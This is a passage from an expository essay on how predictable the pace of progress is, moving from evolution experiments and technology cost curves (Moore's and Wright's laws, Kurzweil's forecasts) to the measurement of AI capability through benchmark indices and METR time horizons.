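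An experiment on antibiotics shows how the range of useful mutations can affect the pace of evolution. *Replaying the Tape of Life* (Lobkovsky and Koonin, 2012) reports that a team led by Erdal Toprak exposed *E. coli* to three drugs, raising the dose as the bacteria became resistant. Against two of the drugs, the bacteria could become resistant through changes in about a dozen genes. Different populations tended to have different mutations, and fitness increased smoothly. Against the third, trimethoprim, the useful mutations were all in one gene and the stretch of DNA that controls it. They appeared in nearly the same order each time, and fitness increased in steps.

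So trimethoprim, the drug with the most predictable path, had the jumpiest progress, as one would expect when a few large contributions dominate the total. The experiment covered only three drugs, and someone who knew the usual order of the trimethoprim mutations could have forecast the steps fairly well. But the results suggest that having many possible routes, which makes the path hard to predict, can make the pace easier to predict.

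### Gould and Conway Morris

Biologists debated whether evolution is predictable long before they could sequence hundreds of genomes. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He thought the result would be completely different: "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again." His main evidence came from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when animals had a wide variety of body plans. Only a few of those plans survived, and Gould saw nothing obviously superior about them. He argued that if *Pikaia*, a small Cambrian animal, had died out, there might be no vertebrates.

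Gould called this *contingency*. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that he never formally defined the term and used it in two ways. It could mean that identical starting points lead to different outcomes, or that an outcome depends on the particular events before it. The citrate eaters are an example of both.

The Cambridge paleontologist Simon Conway Morris took the opposite view, arguing that evolution has surprisingly few workable options, so that even the major steps in the history of life were very probable, if not inevitable. His evidence in *Evolution* (Conway Morris, 2010) is convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same thing. By his count, flight evolved at least twice and possibly four times among the theropod dinosaurs, the group that includes the ancestors of birds. Bacteria and archaea, two very different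 kinds of microbe, each evolved a rotating motor that lets them swim.

He also calls the contingency in Lenski's citrate result "genuine, but of only parochial relevance," because most other microbes can use citrate and *E. coli* in nature sometimes acquires the ability from plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria.

Conway Morris is right that microbes as a group would probably have evolved to use citrate sooner or later, but that forecast covers only the endpoint. Someone watching the 12 flasks in 1988 could not have used it to predict which population would do it or when. One did after about 15 years, and the other 11 did not within 30.

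Much of the disagreement goes away once both sides say how detailed a prediction they mean. Blount and colleagues compare woodpeckers with the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar. Both dig grubs out of dead wood and eat them, but the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a very long finger. Conway Morris could have predicted that some animal would live this way, and Gould could have replied that nobody would have predicted the finger. Orgogozo sorts known cases of repeated evolution by level, from a single letter of DNA up through genes and groups of genes to whole organs. For example, at least 49 animal lineages have independently evolved organs that detect light, but these organs come in six types.

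Some of the disagreement is real, however. Gould thought that mass extinctions worked like lotteries, so that even the existence of vertebrates was a matter of luck. Describing outcomes more generally doesn't make that claim compatible with Conway Morris's. The evidence from convergence can't settle the dispute, because, as Orgogozo notes, biologists tend to pick out striking examples of convergence and then look for an environment that explains them. White fur in snowy places seems an obvious case, but the snow flea, which lives on snow, is black. Some major events, such as the origin of mitochondria, happened only once as far as anyone knows, which makes their probability hard to estimate. Blount and colleagues conclude that close relatives often evolve in similar ways and that different outcomes become more likely the longer lineages have been apart.

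Repetition and contingency can also occur together. Zion and colleagues have kept five *E. coli* populations without new food since 2015, so the bacteria live on the remains of the dead. Excluding bacteria with unusually high mutation rates, about 88% of the mutations were in parts of the genome that mutated in at least two populations. But at about a third of the sites that mutated repeatedly, mutations tended to occur in bacteria that also had a mutation at another site, which suggests that one often had to come first. A forecaster could have predicted well which genes would change but would have found it harder to predict the order.

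### Does the result depend on how one measures fitness?

All of these claims about pace rely on a number for fitness, and biologists don't agree on how to calculate it. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, checked how much this matters for Lenski's experiment. They compared two common measures. Writing L for the logarithm of how much a competitor grows in one cycle of feeding and growth:

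fitness per generation = L(evolved) / L(ancestor) − 1

fitness per cycle = L(evolved) − L(ancestor)

The first is Lenski's measure minus 1, and it can rank two populations differently from the second. Suppose population A doubles 7.2 times while the ancestor in the same flask doubles 4.8 times, and population B doubles 6.5 times while the ancestor doubles 4.2 times. A is ahead of its ancestor by more doublings, 2.4 against 2.3, but B has the higher ratio, about 1.55 against 1.50. This can happen because some evolved bacteria use more food for each division and leave less for the ancestor.

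When Fink and Manhart recalculated the results of the old competitions, the long-term trend was the same by either measure, so the main finding about pace holds. But the ranking of the 12 populations differed between the measures at almost every time point, and even the fittest population depended on the measure. A claim that one population is ahead of another may therefore not hold under both measures.

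Fink and Manhart also used simulations to show that the choice of measure could matter more in other cases. In one invented scenario, fitness per cycle levels off early while fitness per generation keeps rising for the same bacteria. The choice can also affect whether two mutations seem to interact. A mutation that makes bacteria grow faster can seem to interact with others in its effect on fitness per cycle, and a mutation that makes them start growing sooner can seem to do so in its effect on fitness per generation. Anyone who measures AI progress has to make a similar choice of scale.

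### What the flasks keep constant

Lenski's populations get the same medium at the same temperature every day. Each transfer carries over about five million cells, according to the figures Passagem-Santos and colleagues used in their simulations, so population size stays roughly constant. Selection always favors whatever leaves more descendants in that medium. The yeast experiment kept its conditions similarly steady while the 640 populations evolved.

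Changing any of these can change the results. Lobkovsky and Koonin cite evidence that populations take more varied paths when their environment fluctuates, and they list mutation rate and population size among the main influences on how predictable evolution is. Blount and colleagues report that populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved often differ more in another one. Even in Lenski's flasks, the bacteria changed some of the conditions by evolving higher mutation rates and, in one case, the ability to use a new source of food.

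AI developers keep none of these things constant. Their outside conditions change, and so do the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, the nearest equivalents of population size. What counts as a better system also depends on what customers want and which tests researchers care about. If better AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones, as Good expected, an early lead could grow, whereas in the yeast it shrank.

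Unlike AI research, Lenski's experiment also runs on a fixed schedule. The laboratory dilutes the cultures once a day, so anyone can convert the generations in his power law into years.

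## How well can the pace of a technology be forecast from its past?

Nobody can rerun the history of a technology, but forecasters can compare the price records of many technologies and check how well the early years of each record would have predicted the later ones.

Forecasters mostly rely on two rules. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use *Moore's law* more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. *Wright's law* comes from a 1936 study of airplane manufacturing and ties cost to experience instead of time. Under this rule, unit cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If the drop is 20%, a product that costs $100 today will cost $80 once cumulative production doubles and $64 once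 it doubles again.

Writing p for unit cost, p₀ for its starting value, t for years and Q for cumulative production as a multiple of its starting value:

Moore's law: p = p₀ × e^(μt)

Wright's law: p = p₀ × Q^ω

Both μ and ω are negative if the technology is improving. A forecaster can estimate them from past records, and so can use either rule to predict the pace of improvement without knowing what engineers will change to bring the cost down.

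### A steady trend with random shocks

Real costs fall unevenly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, allow for this by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk that leans in one direction:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + shock

The *drift*, μ, is the average yearly change. A drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10% in a typical year. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, K, is the technology's *volatility*. In this model, a technology does not make up the ground it loses in a bad year, whereas populations in the yeast experiment that had fallen behind tended to catch up.

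Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes, takes their average as the drift and extends it τ years ahead. New shocks will arrive during those τ years. Each has variance K², and if they are independent, their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift will also be slightly wrong, because it includes the past shocks. The average of m changes has variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies this average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m. The past shocks are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add:

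variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks and uncertainty about the true drift contribute equally to the forecast error when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, uncertainty about the drift matters more, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon instead of with its square root.

If a technology has a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and 20 past changes, the central forecast for 10 years ahead is e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20) = 0.3375, so the standard deviation is 0.58 on the logarithmic scale. The range within one standard deviation is e^(−1.58) to e^(−0.42), or about 21% to 66% of today's cost. There is about a 4% chance that the cost will not have fallen. These figures treat the volatility as known, and estimating it from the same 20 changes would widen the range a little.

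### Testing the model on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond took most of their records from a Santa Fe Institute database. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Many are industrial chemicals, but the list also includes transistors, hard disks, beer and milk. Transistors got about 39% cheaper each year and milk about 2%. Technologies that improved faster also tended to improve more erratically.

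In each backtest, the researchers used only the latest five yearly changes in cost to forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this from every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 forecasts. To compare a forecast for milk with one for transistors, they divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by √(τ + τ²/m), where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used, here five. If the model is right, the rescaled errors for all technologies and horizons should follow a single distribution.

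The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but their average square was about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by correlated shocks, meaning that a good year tends to follow another good year. They changed the model so that a fraction θ of each shock carries over into the next year:

yearly change = μ + new shock + θ × previous year's shock

With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every horizon. When both the horizon and the record are long, this correction multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9. For the technology in the example, their full formula gives these ranges of one standard deviation either way, as percentages of today's cost:

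| Years ahead | Central forecast | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 42–88% | 37–99% |
| 10 | 37% | 21–66% | 17–80% |
| 20 | 14% | 5–35% | 4–49% |

Over longer horizons, a forecaster is less certain how far the cost will have fallen but can be more confident that it will have fallen at all. With correlated shocks, the chance that the cost will not have fallen is about 15% after five years and 6% after 20.

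The value of 0.63 is somewhat doubtful because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors it is then used to explain. When they estimated θ directly from the individual records, the average was only about 0.25. The higher value may compensate for something else, such as changes in the drift. Some of the records contain trend breaks, which people have also looked for in AI progress. But forecasts improved as the researchers used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that the rates were fairly stable overall. If the rates had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

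In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs also tended to fall a little more slowly than predicted, although few of the records were long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the future price of solar panels, which had fallen from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, after adjusting for inflation. Using 33 yearly changes, they predicted that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. They also compared solar with a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper on average. After about 11 years, solar was more likely than not to be cheaper. Comparing rates can therefore predict part of the form, in this case which technology will be cheaper, if the forecaster already knows the candidates.

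### Time or experience?

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared Wright's law with Moore's law on 51 of the same technologies. Wright's law forecast only slightly better, even though it uses more information and they gave it the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. When one rule overestimated a cost, the other usually did too.

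The two rules agree because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by a constant r each year, the rules give the same forecast, with μ = ω × r. For solar panels, ω was −0.38, which means a 23% fall in cost per doubling, and r was 0.318. Their product is −0.121, the same as the drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. Cumulative production is much smoother than yearly production because one bad year hardly changes the total.

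Past prices rarely show whether costs fall with time or with experience, which matters to anyone planning to change production. Under Wright's law, a government that pays for twice as many solar panels will make later panels cheaper, while Moore's law gives no reason to expect that. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that production causes the fall in cost, since lower prices also lead people to buy more. They cite work by Christopher Magee and others, who found steady exponential improvement even in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

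Wright's law gives the kind of conditional forecast that Popper allowed, namely how much the cost will fall if production grows by a given amount. But forecasting the cost in a particular year also requires a forecast of production.

### Why a trend can outlive the technology behind it

Computing got cheaper through several complete changes in the underlying technology. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil describes Moore's law as the fifth in a series of computing paradigms. He compares a cell phone with the IBM 7094 that he shared with other students at MIT. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, so a dollar bought a billion times as much computing.

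The record can go back this far because it uses calculations per dollar, which can be worked out for vacuum tubes or for a clerk with a pencil, whereas transistors per chip can be counted only as far back as chips exist. Customers also tend to switch to a new kind of machine only when it offers better value. If the old kind stops improving, the best value on sale levels off until a new kind overtakes it, and then rises again. This explains why the trend doesn't go backward when one kind of machine replaces another, but not why progress should continue at the same rate.

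Another reason is that the cost of a calculation depends on chip design, manufacturing, memory and much else, so it can keep falling through many modest improvements even though each eventually runs out. A few huge improvements could still make the decline erratic, but Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of unusually large shocks in their forecast errors. In simulations, such shocks increased the errors mostly at short horizons, but the real errors were also too large at long horizons.

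Companies can also make a forecast come true by adopting it as a target. The engineer Dan Luu recalls in *Futurist predictions* that the chip industry's shared roadmap set targets based on Moore's law and that companies raced to beat them, so progress seemed faster than exponential for a while. Such a target helps sustain the rate of progress when methods change, because engineers whose technique is reaching its limits know how much improvement they have to find elsewhere, and by when. This works only while companies can afford to meet the target.

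Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, test such trends by imagining that history had gone differently. They find it hard to see how technological civilization could have survived the previous 50 years without exponential growth in computing, except perhaps if there had been no free market. They even argue that experts' disagreement about why the trend holds counts in its favor, since removing any one technology or idea then seems unlikely to stop it. This last argument is weak, because a trend that nobody can explain might also stop without anybody seeing why it should. Deutsch's objection to trusting a record without an explanation is similar.

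### The technologies that leave no record

The technologies Farmer and Lafond studied may have been unusually easy to forecast. They chose records mainly because the data were available. A product that failed after three years leaves no 20-year price history, and researchers have more reason to publish a cost curve for something that got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, warn of "a strong sample bias". They think a biased sample almost certainly explains why early studies suggested that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production.

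Dropping the 13 technologies that had not clearly improved makes this worse. Farmer and Lafond judged improvement over each whole record, including the later years that the backtests were supposed to forecast. One of the 13 was nuclear power, whose costs had mostly risen. An early forecaster could not have known to leave it out, and experts in the United States underestimated its costs by a factor of about three for several decades.

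The researchers checked that no small group of technologies was responsible for their result. They removed a random half of the 53, repeated this 10,000 times and found that the errors still grew with the horizon in the same way. This check can't correct for technologies that were never in the database. They also argue that imperfect data made their forecasts look worse than they should have. For example, television sets improved greatly over the years, but their prices alone don't show this.

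The bias probably matters less for a technology with a long record of steady improvement, like solar panels in 2013, than for a young one that might not keep improving.

### Kurzweil's computers and Kurzweil's products

Kurzweil predicted both the pace and the form of technology in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In the chapter on 2009, which the blog Rad Geek People's Daily reproduces, a $1,000 personal computer can perform about a trillion calculations per second. The prediction was about right for a computer with a good graphics card.

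Kurzweil's forecast of computing power for 2019 was much too high. He expected a $4,000 machine, or about $6,000 after inflation, to perform 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with a version of Apple's iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and could do about 11 trillion, which makes the forecast too high by a factor of about 1,800. Another blog post, *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*, found a factor of about 2,000 for a laptop from 2020. A machine built around several graphics processors would have come closer but still fallen far short.

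Kurzweil's two figures imply that computing per dollar would grow 5,000-fold between 2009 and 2019, doubling about every 10 months. Under the more usual assumption of a doubling every 18 months, growth would be about 100-fold. His figure for 2019 was therefore some 50 times higher than a simple extrapolation from his own figure for 2009, and even that extrapolation is more than 30 times higher than the iMac Pro's figure.

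Kurzweil expected the growth rate to keep growing. Studies cited by Farmer and Lafond give this some support, since they found faster-than-exponential improvement in computers over long periods. But Luu complains that Kurzweil relied on the shape of a curve and ignored the mechanism behind it. According to Luu, chip engineers at the time widely expected that the fastest progress would be temporary and that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in performance. Knowing something about the form of the technology would have improved the forecast of its pace.

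Kurzweil's predictions of products and uses were often half right. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie notes that Kurzweil correctly predicted that portable computers would become much thinner and lighter by 2009. But Kurzweil also predicted that they would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He expected students to work with computers mainly by voice and stylus while software did the teaching.

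Armstrong and colleagues divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them in random order, counting anything that had come true by 2011. Of the 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" (27% and 15%) and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers couldn't classify the rest. *Assessing Kurzweil*, an earlier account of the same project, reports that a second group of volunteers gave lower marks, with 30% true and 57% false, but that group's grading was neither blinded nor randomized. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse, and volunteers judged about half of them simply false.

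According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil told a blogger that 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and another 13 were essentially correct. He defended a prediction about displays built into eyeglasses by arguing that he had never said they would be common. Luu, using a list of predictions from Wikipedia, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, although a reply, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, questions that way of judging a track record. Kurzweil and Luu used different lists and standards, so their figures don't measure quite the same thing. A forecast of calculations per dollar is much easier to score, though people can still argue about which computer to use.

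The number of predictions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is because, as commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted, many of them depend on one another. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so a wrong prediction about roads counted as half right.

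Armstrong and colleagues thought a 42% success rate was impressive for such specific predictions, and took it as support for Kurzweil's model of exponential growth in computing. They recommended paying more attention to the model than to his judgment. But the 42% combines predictions about computing power with predictions about schools, roads and clothing, so it doesn't show that he was better at predicting pace. The error of more than a thousandfold for 2019, which came after their paper, counts against the model.

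A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil had generally predicted software much better than hardware. He expected chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but chips were still made of silicon. He correctly expected neural networks to be in wide use by then.

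## What is the rate of AI progress a rate of?

Farmer and Lafond could compare milk with transistors because both have a price. AI models have prices too, but people who ask how fast AI is progressing mostly want to know how much more it can do, and nobody has a unit for that. Researchers usually test each model on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and track how the scores change from one model to the next.

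A single benchmark can measure only a short stretch of AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. WinoGrande has *saturated*, as most benchmarks do within years or even months of their introduction. When scores stop rising at 98%, the test can no longer show whether AI is improving.

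The kinds of tasks AI can do also change. Early language models could do little more than continue a piece of text, while current ones can write programs, run them and fix the errors. Multiple-choice questions can't show that difference, and long programming jobs would have shown nothing about the early models. To follow progress over many years, researchers have to combine several tests or find something that very different tasks have in common. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares tasks by how long people take to do them.

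### Combining many tests

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, give each model one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is then:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The *logistic function*, σ, is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above and 95% when it is three units above. A larger α means the benchmark's questions are more similar in difficulty, so scores rise over a narrower range of capability.

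Nobody knows any of these numbers in advance, so the researchers estimate them all together. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and three models take them. The oldest model scores 50% on the easy test. The middle model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard test, and the newest scores 73% on the hard test. The middle model is two units above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is three units harder. The newest model is one unit above the hard test's difficulty, which puts it four units ahead of the oldest, although the two never took the same test.

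Real scores don't fit together exactly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the values that fit best. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, keeping only models that had taken at least four of them. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. The program doesn't use release dates, so the result doesn't assume any trend over time.

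The scores don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave every prediction the same, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a different zero and unit.

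One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But it doesn't capture models' particular strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

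### Timing people

METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The term does not refer to how far ahead a forecast looks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. They range from single steps that take seconds to projects that take more than a day of work.

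METR pays professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

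METR now runs each model six times on every task. (In the original measurements it was around eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.) METR then fits a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person t minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

This is the logistic curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The chance of success is 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so:

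50% time horizon = 2^(a/b)

A model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 has a time horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its chance of success is about 77% on a 32-minute task and 23% on a 512-minute one. For an 80% chance of success, the task can't be longer than about 26 minutes.

A model's time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When AI systems succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

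From 2019 to early 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR found that an exponential curve fit this record much better than a straight line.

Tasks that take people longer aren't necessarily harder for a computer, so *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are. It estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks only from which models succeeded at them. This difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation. *BRIDGE* then estimated time horizons on other benchmarks and found that they doubled about every six months, although it still relied on METR's timings to convert difficulty into hours.

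The capability index also agrees closely with METR's results. Ho and colleagues give a formula for converting one into the other:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, not far from METR's own figure. An increase of 0.55 units a year means the time horizon grows 7.6-fold a year. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line on Epoch AI's chart and as an exponential curve on METR's.

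### When the tasks run out

The 50% point is easy to find when a model completes most short tasks and fails most long ones. When the model completes nearly every task, the point falls among the longest tasks or beyond them. METR has few long tasks, and its figures for how long those take people are more likely to be guesses. In March, soon after joining METR, Cotra (2026) described this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

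That same month METR tested an early version of a more capable Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is about 19 months of progress at one doubling every seven months. When METR published the result in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

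Small analytical decisions also matter more near the limit. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

Adding harder tasks also changes the measurements of old models. When METR moved to a larger set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). Growth therefore looked faster, although none of the models had changed. METR noted that the new doubling time was within the confidence interval of the old one.

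In November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Tasks like these are closer to research, but no program can check the answers.

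### How much depends on METR?

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from the computing power used to train models, but gave up and audited the evidence instead. Of the 62 AI systems in his record, which runs to August 2026, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems with downloadable weights have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. The gaps depend on what companies choose to disclose, so a forecaster can't treat the seven complete cases as a random sample.

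Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR's time horizon measurements. A flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 separate studies would be. The percentage describes only the records Costa chose. He complains that no other organization has a comparable long-running series to check METR's against, but he doesn't blame METR.

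Costa compared METR's old and new task sets using the seven models tested on both. A doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponded, on average, to a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones, with a 95% interval from about 2.0 to 2.6. Seven models are too few to settle how large the effect is, but someone who takes early measurements from the old version and later ones from the new could mistake the change of tasks for a change in pace. He concludes only that a forecast should specify the version of the test and how the forecaster has linked it to earlier versions, not that forecasting is impossible.

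Errors in the human timings affect the estimated length of the time horizons more than their rate of growth. In November the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* without treating each human time as exact. Allowing for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

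If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's time horizon doubles and the ratios between models stay the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and time horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

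### Steady or accelerating?

Even perfectly accurate time horizons would not show whether AI ability is growing steadily. Lewis's essay *General capability* (August 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI ability is an *interval scale*, meaning that one more unit always stands for the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. An exam usually isn't one for mathematical ability. A student who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but the difference in ability between them may not be the same as between students who get 6 and 8.

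Suppose a company releases four models, six months apart, with time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The last column uses the same slope as the earlier example, b = 0.6:

| Model | Time horizon | log₂ of the time horizon | Chance of completing a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| Second | 2 hours | 1 | 65% |
| Third | 4 hours | 2 | 77% |
| Fourth | 8 hours | 3 | 86% |

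Three correct charts of the same progress show different trends. Progress is accelerating when plotted in hours, with gains of 1, 2 and 4. It is steady when plotted as the logarithm of those hours, and slowing when plotted as the chance of completing a one-hour task, with gains of 15, 12 and 9 percentage points.

This happens with real data too. Costa compared the scores of six models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with their scores on the harder MMLU-Pro. The gaps between models on MMLU-Pro were about 1.3 times as large in percentage points, about the same size on the logistic scale, and nearly twice as large on a logarithmic scale.

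Lewis uses two Anthropic models to argue against hours as a scale of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to hours, this one upgrade would have added more ability than all previous AI progress. Lewis admits that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and that its measurement was very uncertain. But any steady doubling has a similar result. For example, if the time horizon doubles every six months, the latest seven months always add more than all the time before them.

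Lewis suspects that the exponential curve reflects how people work more than how AI improves. As a problem gets harder for somebody, the time they need rises exponentially, and a less able person needs some multiple of the time a more able one does. For instance, METR's engineers were about 10 times faster than the contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code. If he is right, ability is closer to the logarithm of the time horizon and has grown more or less in a straight line.

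But Lewis doesn't accept the straight line on Epoch AI's chart as the true picture either. The step sizes in the capability index depend on the choice of a logistic curve, and Ho and colleagues found that a different curve fitted the scores equally well. Changing the curve mostly affects small gaps between models. The more important assumption is that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, only shifted or stretched. Without it, Lewis argues, the scores give only the order of the models. He also notes that researchers design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the AI.

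Using the index, Ho and colleagues were surprised to find that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people had been less impressed by the later step. They suggested that people had grown used to the many models released in between, or that there was too little data on the early models. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the sizes of such gaps are products of the method. He says Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index, but maintains that equal steps on it represent equal gains in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is.

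METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day's work in any job, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work.

Lewis is right that "steady" and "accelerating" describe a measure and not AI ability itself. His argument is weaker against someone who wants to know about hours, since a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. He replies that hours don't translate simply into usefulness. Time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026. Over the same period, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding that AI slowed them down by about 20% to finding, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20%. Lewis thinks economic figures, such as what customers will pay for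 a better model, are the least bad summary of progress.

### Are all doublings equal?

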